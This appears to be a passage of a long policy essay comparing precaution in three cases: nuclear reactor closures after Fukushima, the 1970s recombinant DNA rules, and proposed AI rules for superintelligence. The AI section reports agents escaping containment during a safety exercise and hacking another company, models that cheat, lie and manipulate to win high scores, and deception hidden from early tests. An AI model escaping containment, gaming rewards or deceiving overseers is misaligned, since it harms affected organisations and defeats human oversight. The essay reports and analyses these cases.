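The executives' doubts were a fair reason to study the estimate further before building a huge sea wall, but a poor reason to do nothing in the meantime. Watertight doors and a few generators on higher ground would have cost far less than a wall and would have helped in a flood from any cause. One air-cooled generator survived the tsunami, and operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6, which stood on slightly higher ground.

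### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres up the coast, was closer to the earthquake, and the tsunami there reached about 13 metres. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had also first estimated a tsunami height of about three metres, but built the plant 14.8 metres above the sea. Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer and former vice-president of the company, had argued for a high site because of a tsunami that devastated the same coast in the year 869. All three reactors shut down safely, and more than 300 people who had lost their homes took shelter in the plant's gymnasium.

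Onagawa also had some luck. The earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, leaving it less than a metre above the water, and one of the plant's five external power lines kept working. Still, two companies with similar early estimates reached very different designs, and the safer one was affordable. Tohoku Electric could choose it without predicting the 2011 earthquake, as long as it doubted that a few decades of measurements included the worst tsunami.

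### Closed reactors and cold homes in Japan

Japan first closed the reactors in areas with a high earthquake risk, then gradually closed the others as public concern grew. By May 2012 none was running. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity, and power companies replaced most of it by burning imported fossil fuels in old plants. This cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of national income.

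In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) examined how the higher electricity prices affected people's health. They used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of the population. Each region had one power company, which needed government permission to raise its basic prices. Prices rose by different amounts at different times.

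| Region | Nuclear share of power before 2011 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

These differences let the researchers separate the effect of price from that of the season or the national economy. The working paper *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that a 10% rise in price cut household electricity use by about 3%, with a two-month delay. The response was stronger in winter than in summer. Most homes in these cities use electricity for heating.

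The researchers then compared deaths with hourly temperatures. Each additional hour below freezing, rather than between 15 and 19 degrees, raised the monthly death rate by 0.028%. A 10% increase in price made this effect about a third stronger. They found the price effect in deaths from heart and circulatory disease, which cold weather is known to cause, but not at milder temperatures, so it is less likely to be a coincidence.

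On average, 1,683 people a year in the 21 cities died because of temperatures below freezing. The researchers attributed 320 of these deaths to higher prices, or 1,280 over the four years from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of Japan responded in the same way, the national total was over 4,500. The working paper and the journal version give the same estimates, but only the working paper concludes that closing the reactors caused "more harm than good".

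The more cautious wording seems right, because the calculation attributes the whole price increase to the closures. Prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, and oil was expensive in those years. If prices elsewhere would have risen as much without the closures, between a third and a half of the increase in Tokyo, Hokkaido and Kansai had other causes. The national total would then be roughly 2,300 to 3,000 deaths. This correction is probably too large, since Okinawa depended more on fossil fuels than other regions did, so expensive oil would have raised its prices more.

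He and Tanaka studied another consequence of the closures, the government's campaigns to prevent blackouts by asking people to save electricity. In the summer of 2011, the target for the Tokyo region was a 15% cut. Officials recommended using fans instead of air conditioning, or setting air conditioners to 28°C if people had to use them. The average setting in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas rose from 24.1 to 26.4°C. By comparing regions with different targets, the researchers estimated that the campaigns caused nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, many of them on very hot days.

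That is about seven times the annual toll estimated by Neidell and colleagues, who found no clear effect of prices on deaths from heat. Both studies may be right, because by He and Tanaka's calculation, higher prices explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use, and the rest came mainly from appeals to save power. But adding the two totals could count some deaths twice. The government could also have prevented some of the deaths from heat without restarting any reactors, by telling old people to keep their air conditioning on and asking factories and offices to save more power.

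### Coal and air pollution in Germany

German politicians had argued about nuclear power for decades. In about 2000, a government of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated a plan to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. After the Fukushima accident, about 250,000 people joined protests across Germany. Merkel returned to a version of the earlier plan, and eight of the seventeen reactors closed immediately.

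In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. They collected hourly data on demand, fuel prices, weather and power plant output, and trained a computer model to predict each plant's output under given conditions. They then ran the model with and without the closed reactors. The difference in output showed which plants had made up for the lost nuclear power, and data on each plant's emissions showed how much pollution this had added.

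Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. The researchers put the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes their estimate of 1,100 additional deaths a year. These figures imply a value of about $7.6 million per death. If each death were valued at the £1.6 million that British officials used for pandemic stockpiles, the total cost would be roughly half as large.

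When Jarvis and the same co-authors published the study in a journal (2022), they lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of the cost still came from deaths caused by air pollution. The new range replaces the first estimate of $12 billion, and even its top is well below that figure.

Germany's coal output stayed roughly constant between 2010 and 2017, while its wind, solar and other renewable capacity more than doubled. According to the study, coal output would have fallen if the reactors had stayed open. But Germany might have built fewer wind farms if it had kept more nuclear power, in which case the closures did less harm than the model implies. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, reports that coal and imports remained the main replacements through 2019 even after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewables.

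Germany would also have closed many of these reactors within a few years under its 2000 plan. The study compares the closures with a Germany that kept the reactors running, which is the right comparison for judging whether to close them at all. But this comparison overstates the effect of the 2011 decision if a later government would have reversed Merkel's extension anyway.

### The accident's toll

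Very few people have died from the radiation released at Fukushima. Neidell and colleagues found no death directly attributable to it, though in 2018 the Japanese government accepted that radiation had caused one worker's fatal lung cancer. Neidell and colleagues also cite a projection of 130 radiation deaths in total. The evacuation killed far more people. By March 2015, a newspaper that surveyed local authorities had counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, many of them old people whom officials had moved from hospitals and care homes. Adding the projected radiation deaths gives 1,362.

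So most of the people who died because of the accident died from the evacuation, which was meant to protect them. Officials had to order some evacuations before they knew how much radiation would escape, and without any evacuation more people might have developed cancer. But for hospital patients who could have stayed indoors with nurses, leaving by bus was probably more dangerous than staying.

The estimate of 4,500 deaths from higher prices is more than three times the accident's toll of 1,362. The claim that the closures killed more people than the accident depends on applying the results from 21 cities to the whole country, since the 1,280 deaths in those cities are slightly fewer than 1,362. Comparing the two tolls is also the wrong way to judge the policy, because closing the other reactors lowered the chance of another accident but could not save anyone from the one that had already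 happened.

The case for closing the reactors looks weaker on that basis. Higher prices caused about 1,100 deaths a year, so the closures would have saved lives on balance only if they had prevented an accident like Fukushima about every 15 months. If the death totals are lowered to allow for Okinawa's price rise, the interval is about two years. Japan had operated dozens of reactors for decades with only one such accident.

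### A worse accident

The accident did much harm that a count of deaths leaves out. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and some towns stayed empty for years. The next accident could also be worse. Wind carried much of the radiation from Fukushima out over the Pacific. In late March 2011, Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, gave the prime minister a worst-case scenario in which people as far as 250 kilometres away, including those in Tokyo, might have to leave.

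A rough calculation shows how bad an accident would have to be to justify the German closures on cost alone. Reactors around the world have run for a combined total of about 20,000 years and have had two accidents in the highest category of severity, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one for every 10,000 years of operation, so ten German reactors would together have about a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year. The accident would have to cost

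€3 billion to €8 billion ÷ 0.001 = €3 trillion to €8 trillion

for the closures to break even. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at 23.4 trillion yen, or about €150 billion.

Two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate. The chance may have been lower in Germany, which has no comparable tsunamis and never used the Chernobyl design, or higher for reasons nobody had thought of, as it was at Fukushima. If the losses from nuclear accidents have a fat tail, the worst accident so far is also a poor guide to the worst possible. An accident that made a large German city uninhabitable might cost trillions. Anyone defending the closures on these grounds has to argue that such an accident is roughly as likely as the two on record suggest, or that the annual cost of the closures is much lower than the study found.

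Many Germans would reject this way of deciding. In a 2015 survey, 81% of residents supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that they lacked information about its costs, and that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can't trace a death from air pollution to a particular power plant. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the voters were wrong. People may reasonably mind losing a whole region more than the same number of scattered deaths, or may not want to leave nuclear waste to later generations, and a democracy is entitled to act on such preferences even when that has costs.

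The argument from democracy is strongest when voters know the consequences of what they choose. Few politicians told Germans that closing reactors before coal plants would cause about a thousand deaths a year, and people with lung or heart disease were at greater risk than others. Germany could have respected the public's fear of accidents and still prevented many of those deaths by closing its coal plants first.

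### Strengthening a plant or giving up the technology

Tohoku Electric paid for Onagawa's high site once, in construction and somewhat higher pumping costs. The plant then produced electricity for almost thirty years much as it would have on lower ground. A country that closes its reactors is worse off in every ordinary year, because people still need electricity and the replacement source has dangers of its own. It therefore makes sense to strengthen a plant against an event that has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year, even where the same chance would not justify abandoning the technology.

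Strengthening a nuclear plant protects it against only some dangers. A sea wall, for example, stops tsunamis up to a certain height but does nothing about a fire, an attack or a mistake by the operators. Closing a reactor eventually removes almost all of the dangers, including those nobody has identified, although the used fuel remains dangerous and needs storage. Closure is the better choice for a plant that engineers cannot make safe at a reasonable price, such as one built on an active fault.

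The choice also differs for old and new plants. Neidell and colleagues point out that a new reactor is expensive to build but an existing one is cheap to run. A government can therefore decide against new reactors without closing the ones it has, and its citizens give up much less than if it closed those too.

Japan has gradually moved from closing its reactors to strengthening them. It set up a new regulator in 2012 and introduced stricter standards in 2013, and the first reactor restarted under them in August 2015. A reactor at the Onagawa plant restarted in 2024 behind a new sea wall that rises 29 metres above sea level. The energy plan that the cabinet approved in February 2025 dropped the aim of depending on nuclear power as little as possible and set a target for it to supply about 20% of electricity by 2040. By early 2026 companies had restarted fifteen reactors, including Tokyo Electric's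 first since the accident.

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. WePlanet, a group that campaigns for nuclear power, estimates in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) that the phase-out has caused 24,000 early deaths, and 950 million tonnes of additional carbon dioxide emissions by March 2026. In January 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the phase-out a serious strategic mistake, but operators were already dismantling the plants. Japan kept most of its reactors intact while they were closed and could restart them when opinion changed, whereas Germany would have to rebuild much of what it has taken apart.

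## Safety rules for recombinant DNA research

In the mid-1970s biologists wrote strict safety rules for recombinant DNA research before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. The extreme case they feared was an epidemic caused by altered bacteria. They expected to relax the rules if the danger proved smaller than they feared, and by 1981 American officials had exempted most experiments. People now cite the episode as a model for governing other technologies, though they disagree about whether it went well and why.

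Recombinant DNA techniques join genes from different species. Talbot describes a typical experiment in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. A bacterium has a main chromosome and small loops of DNA called plasmids. A scientist removes a plasmid, cuts it open with an enzyme and mixes it with pieces of DNA from another organism, such as a frog or a human. Some of the plasmids close up with a foreign piece inside. The scientist puts these back into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA is foreign, but that can be enough to make a human protein such as insulin.

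### The pause and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, to that of a virus that infects bacteria. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, Berg planned to put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium. SV40 causes tumours in mice and can turn human cells cancerous, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Millions of people had received SV40 in contaminated early polio vaccines without any known harm, but nobody knew what its genes would do inside gut bacteria, which could multiply after escaping.

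In a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. They also called for an international conference and official guidelines.

About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the research should go ahead with safeguards and that a few experiments should wait. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, they recommended starting with stricter protection and adjusting it as methods improved and estimates of the risk changed. They recognised that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely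 than they suspected.

Not everyone at the meeting wanted rules. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, Cobb (2025) recounts that James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, heckled that scientists couldn't even measure the risks. But lawyers warned that if scientists did not regulate themselves, less sympathetic people would do it for them.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, set up an advisory committee that first met the day after the Asilomar conference. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976. They bound only researchers with NIH money, but other federal agencies soon adopted them. In the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, the NIH explained that its conditions for research were stricter than those recommended at Asilomar.

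### Matching containment to the supposed hazard

The guidelines ranked experiments by their presumed danger because nobody had measured the actual danger. According to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977), each permitted experiment required a level of physical containment, to keep bacteria inside the laboratory, and a level of biological containment, to make any escaped bacteria unlikely to survive.

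| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice for a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain procedures |
| P3 | Lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air flows inwards |
| P4 | An isolated laboratory with airtight cabinets and built-in gloves |
| EK1 | *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain that does not usually settle in the human gut |
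| EK2 | K-12 altered so that, in laboratory tests, it hardly ever survives outside special conditions |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed tests in animals or people |

The required levels depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. DNA from humans and other primates ranked highest because it might contain hidden viruses that infect people, or genes that act in the human body. A random mixture of fragments from a bird required P3 and EK2, and one from a plant required P2 and EK1. If a researcher purified a single fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes, the required level could drop one step on either scale. The guidelines also banned some experiments, including any with genes for the most powerful toxins and any release of altered organisms into the environment.

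The 1976 rules required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3 for a random mixture of human DNA fragments in K-12. No EK3 strain existed, so researchers needed one of the few P4 laboratories. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert faced such restrictions when he tried to make human insulin in bacteria. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he describes flying a team and its equipment to Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment. They worked there for a month without success. They changed all their clothes and showered whenever they entered or left the laboratory, and had gas masks ready in case of an alarm.

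Five years after the first guidelines, a scientist could put human DNA into K-12 in an ordinary microbiology laboratory. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how the rules were loosened. At the end of 1978, a general revision lowered containment levels and exempted the experiments that seemed least dangerous. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed the rules for many K-12 experiments, and in July 1981 it exempted from the guidelines research with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies.

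### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The most influential evidence came from a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Experts there agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Some of this knowledge had been available before the NIH issued its rules. Donald Fredrickson, then the agency's director, regretted that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he says that within six months the rules clearly needed revision.

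Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, also planned a direct test. Their team put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into K-12 bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice. Opponents sued in May 1977 to stop the study, but a court refused to block it in March 1978. The mice did not become infected. The team published its results in 1979, after the first relaxation of the rules took effect, so the decision to relax them rested mainly on expert judgement and older evidence. The NIH did not adopt a full programme of risk-assessment experiments until September 1979.

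The strict rules had made such evidence harder to collect. In the preface to a later memoir, Fredrickson says that by limiting experiments, the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". An authority that waits for evidence before relaxing a rule may therefore need to allow some risky research, under heavy protection, to get that evidence.

### Thirty months without a revision

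The NIH promised in its 1976 guidelines to review them at least once a year, but the first revision took effect on 2 January 1979, thirty months after they appeared. The NIH had not set a procedure for changing them. Its committee began drafting new rules in January 1977 and then had to get them through two public hearings, further meetings of experts, an environmental assessment and a long review by the agency's parent department. By then opponents of the research were mostly attacking the way the NIH made decisions. Researchers also had to get NIH approval for every change to a project already under way.

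LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, thought the lack of a clear process for revising the original rules may have done more harm than their strictness. Britain's effort to contain swine flu in 2009 also lacked a clear rule for when to stop.

Under the revised guidelines, anyone could propose a change to the rules. The NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting. The committee discussed it in public and voted, and a senior official then decided. Talbot lists 13 sets of changes published between April 1979 and August 1982.

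By 1979 Congress had lost interest in passing a law and the evidence was better, so the new procedure was not the only reason for the faster pace. Although Britain had chosen a short set of minimum rules that officials could develop case by case, while the Americans wrote a detailed code, Walters observed that industrialised countries seemed to relax their rules at roughly the same time. The American procedure may therefore explain less of the change than a comparison of the two periods suggests.

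In 1981 David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, proposed with a colleague to make the rules voluntary and remove all penalties. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding, and they still are.

### The cost of the delay

Walters estimated in 2000 that Asilomar and the NIH committee had delayed the research by no more than two or three years. He admired the committee and had served on it, so he may have favoured a low figure, but the dates make it plausible. The strictest rules lasted thirty months, and even then most experiments could continue at some level of containment. But an experiment covered by the 1974 pause, and then impractical until the 1979 revision, would have waited about four and a half years.

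Important work also went ahead under the rules. Scientists in San Francisco announced in May 1977 that they had cloned the rat insulin gene. In August 1978, researchers at Genentech, a new company, got bacteria to make human insulin using genes they had synthesised chemically. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* reports that the Harvard team, which used cloned genes, faced more extensive restrictions. The rules may have had more effect on which team succeeded first than on how soon a team succeeded. American regulators approved the new insulin in 1982, only about a decade after the first reports of recombinant DNA.

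A two-year delay does little lasting damage to a science, but a patient who needs a medicine during that time can die without it. Delaying recombinant insulin probably did little harm, because most diabetics could use insulin from pigs and cattle. The harm would be greater for a disease with no existing treatment.

Some of the burden fell on people outside the laboratory. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978, when he was also running the whole NIH. Some researchers did not comply with the rules. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* examines several disputed experiments, including the cloning of rat insulin in San Francisco, where scientists initially used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified.

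### A hazard that may never have existed

The light burden of the rules is less impressive if there was never any danger to guard against. By 1983 scientists had produced millions of recombinant clones in thousands of laboratories without any demonstrated harm. In their fiftieth-anniversary review, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) judge that the fears of dangerous new microbes were "greatly overstated". Containment can't be the main reason for the lack of demonstrated harm, because the laboratories' record stayed good after the NIH exempted most of the work.

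This does not make the early caution a mistake. Walters points out that in 1975 scientists had no firm basis for estimating the danger, but already knew that laboratory workers could catch infections from their experiments. The episode shows the burden that rules for an extreme case impose when events turn out ordinary, but nobody learned whether a P3 laboratory would have prevented an epidemic.

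The good safety record also could not rule out rare or delayed harms. If scientists had made three million clones without an accident, and each was an independent trial, they could be about 95% confident that the chance of harm was below one in a million per clone, but they could not exclude a much rarer disaster. If a tumour virus in gut bacteria caused cancer only after twenty years, the NIH would have dropped most of its rules long before doctors noticed. Relaxing rules in stages is safe only if signs of danger appear before the protections are removed.

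### Funding conditions and local laws

The NIH could change its guidelines without Congress because they were conditions for receiving NIH funding. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had passed, scientists might have needed another law to relax it.

The NIH could still enforce its rules through funding conditions. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients abroad without permission. The NIH penalised his existing grants and limited his ability to win new ones for three years. But the threat of losing grants meant little to a company with private investors. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with the NIH, but registration was voluntary.

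Local governments filled part of the gap. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, suspended the riskier research while a panel of residents studied it. The panel, which included a nurse and the owner of a heating oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. It recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with some additions. In 1977 the council wrote the expanded rules into law and banned P4 work. David Baltimore complained that the city forbade research that the NIH allowed.

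The local laws multiplied as the federal rules relaxed. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that ninety communities in the Boston area had them by 2024. This supports the view that laws are harder to remove than funding conditions. But the area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, so the laws can't have been very damaging.

Some companies came to prefer having safety rules. When the biotechnology firm Biogen was choosing an American site in 1980, its managers noted that Cambridge had stricter rules than other cities but had already settled its argument over the research, while neighbouring towns might still ban it. The city's 1977 law had lapsed by accident, and Biogen helped to revive and adapt it. The firm accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and objected mainly to a full annual review of its permit. Biogen was about to spend millions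 on a building, so it cared more about whether the rules would last than whether they were lenient.

Rules that change every three months are harder to justify once factories are involved. University researchers could use each relaxation at once, but an investor in a factory wanted to know the rules for years ahead. A fixed procedure can serve both if it lets officials remove requirements easily but makes it harder to add new ones without notice. However, such a procedure would also slow the response to a real danger.

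### Questions left out in 1975

The organisers of Asilomar limited the discussion to laboratory safety, excluding human genetic engineering and possible abuses of the research. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetically modified crops, wrote that the conference focused "on the means, not the ends". According to *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, Berg later said researchers had feared that a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the participants in an open letter that the public had to take part in decisions about the research.

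The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, but it left out a danger that turned out to be real. The participants did not discuss biological weapons because a recent treaty seemed to have dealt with them. However, the Soviet Union had just begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb reports that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. In June 1982 the NIH committee voted against adding a ban on using recombinant DNA for weapons because the treaty already covered it. Containment levels protect against accidents. A government trying to make a weapon is a different kind of extreme case, and containment levels would hardly stop it.

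*Scientific slop*, an October 2026 paper on AI-generated research, judges Asilomar more harshly, as a rhetorical success and a substantive failure, partly because scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within a decade as competition grew. Scheffler also links the loosening of federal rules to President Reagan's deregulation policy. But the NIH had relaxed its rules three times before Reagan took office in January 1981, and the first revision followed the Falmouth workshop. Commercial pressure may have sped up the changes, but good scientific evidence also supported them. The criticism of what the rules left out is stronger.

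### The anniversary meeting and AI

About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the anniversary. They published 27 statements, each supported by at least a tenth of the participants, and did not try to agree on a single set of rules. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist who helped lead the discussions on AI, called the original guidelines a success in his review with Casadevall. But he doubted that anyone could repeat the 1975 meeting. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), he explains that very few people could do the work then, whereas the tools are now cheap and widespread. He also thinks the stakes are higher and that researchers should not make such decisions alone.

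One group proposed adapting the containment levels to AI models used in biology. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes a system of "data access levels", under which access would depend on how much risk a model posed. The group thought this would not be enough, so it also suggested checking users' credentials and flagging users of concern. Another group wanted separate rules for each stage of development, from accessing data to making biological molecules.

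The participants discussed Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, which shows how hard this would be. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Within a month of its publication, a user had put the missing data back and posted the new version online. A laboratory can move an experiment from P2 to P3 if it looks more dangerous than expected, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. This favours starting with strict rules and relaxing them later, and is a problem for triggers that tighten rules on AI only once danger appears. But strict rules are harder to enforce when developers don't depend on one public funder.

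Cobb, who attended the meeting, concluded that the time to debate a technology is before it is commercialized. By that standard, it is already too late to do much to restrict AI. Cambridge's experience is somewhat more encouraging, because the city imposed inspections and fees on Biogen after investors had funded the company. Biogen accepted them partly because its scientists wanted to work near Harvard and MIT, and a city with less to offer might have lost the company.

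## AI policies designed for superintelligence

Like the biologists of the 1970s, some legislators and researchers now want strict rules for superintelligence, an extreme case that nobody has observed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, uses the word for AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Some forecasters expect such a system within a year or two, while others think the concept is confused.

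The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against designing policy for superintelligence in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They predict that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity figures for almost forty years, until factory owners had rebuilt their plants around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread about as slowly. They call this their median outcome and decline to give it a probability.

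### How limits on powerful AI could backfire

Their main target is nonproliferation, policies that limit how many people or organisations can have powerful AI. A government might require a licence to build it, restrict exports of the chips it runs on, or forbid companies to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Such limits look attractive if superintelligence is coming, because officials can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands.

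If AI is normal, the same limits mostly give those companies more power. Narayanan and Kapoor think the most likely harms of normal AI come from people and organisations that use it for their own ends, for instance to watch citizens, worsen working conditions or undermine democracy. Licensing protects licence holders from competition and leaves only their researchers with the access needed for serious safety work.

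Software companies also use AI to find flaws in their own programs before attackers do, and Google has built language models into its testing tools. If a government made models useless for this work, law-abiding defenders would lose them, but a determined attacker could train another. A model also cannot easily tell an attacker from anyone else, because a fraudster may ask it only for a persuasive email, as a marketing department would. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve the filters, browsers and operating systems that stop a fraudulent email from doing damage.

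A country with only a few models also has single points of failure. When many applications depend on the same model, anyone who finds a flaw in it can attack them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relies on restricting access to powerful models has little protection left if somebody steals one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such limits would last, since many organisations know how to train capable models and the cost keeps falling.

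This account is plausible, but it rests mostly on analogies, because no government has yet restricted AI so severely. It also assumes that AI does harm mainly when people deploy it, and that society can therefore build its defences around applications. A 2026 incident doesn't fit that assumption well. More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Rules on how customers use AI would not have applied to a developer's own test, although better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the attack.

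### Four groups of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend replacing nonproliferation with resilience, the capacity to limit and recover from harm, including harm nobody foresaw. They sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | No regret |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, technical experts in government | No regret |
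| Protecting against specific harms | Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No regret |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open release of models, AI for defenders, several competing regulators | Helps if AI is normal, but could make a superintelligence harder to control |

They advise governments to pursue the fourth group cautiously for now and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently. This plan is adaptive, but it lacks a clear trigger for changing course. One measure they suggest tracking is how fast people adopt new AI applications, which could give warning of trouble from ordinary products. But a company might develop a superintelligence before anyone outside had adopted it. Open release is also very hard to reverse, as with Evo 2, so a government that changed course would be unable to control the most important copies.

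Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculating expected losses as a way to choose AI policies. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents from records of earlier ones, but there is no such record or reliable model for AI catastrophe, so forecasters' estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They call instead for policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

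Their first three groups pass this test. The fourth fails it by their own account, so anyone who recommends it is betting that superintelligence is unlikely or far off, even if they don't state the odds. Supporters of nonproliferation are betting that superintelligence is likely and near.

### The case for acting before there is proof

The opposing case begins with AI that does AI research. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027*. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then in 2027 become good enough at programming to speed up AI research substantially. This sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Meanwhile China steals the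 leading American model and the two countries race each other.

If people lost control of AI systems far more capable than themselves, governments could no longer correct a policy designed for the ordinary case. Governments usually learn from accidents, as Japan did when it set up a new nuclear regulator after Fukushima. That works because they are still in charge afterwards. With these AI systems, they would have to correct the policy before losing control, while experts still disagree about the evidence.

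Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, as a speculative risk. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements settled the question. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, and others from that project objected to setting a risk aside because it is speculative.

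The asteroid example supports their side of the argument. Astronomers had seven years to measure the asteroid, and it did not speed up in that time. If AI begins to automate its own development, the observation that settles the question may come too late to be useful. In the three-plan example, a late warning made the adaptive plan no better than the others.

Paul Christiano, who co-invented a training technique behind ChatGPT and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave more specific evidence in three lectures in November 2026. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he explains that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

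Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones, and that one which took commands too literally would fail early. But a model that hides its cheating could pass these early tests. They consider deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can inspect a model's internal workings. Christiano thinks developers cannot yet count on any of the available remedies. He would probably want the industry to slow down now, until it has the security and management it would need to stop quickly later.

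The AI Futures Project has since proposed how to use the extra time. Its *AI 2040* presents a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* stresses that the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander presented it to his readers in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the plan amounts to a treaty on computing power in place of voluntary promises by companies.

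A ten-year delay sounds very expensive, but Plan A predicts enough economic growth to pay for it. Its economic model projects that the average person will become about 200 times richer during the 2030s, even with strict limits on AI and robots. If AI is a normal technology, there will be no such growth to cover the cost of the delay, and a treaty restricting computing power would still hold back medicine, science and ordinary business.

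A reader of the announcement pointed out that a government expecting superintelligence soon might prefer taking over the AI companies to signing such a treaty with China, while a government that does not expect it soon has no reason to sign.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

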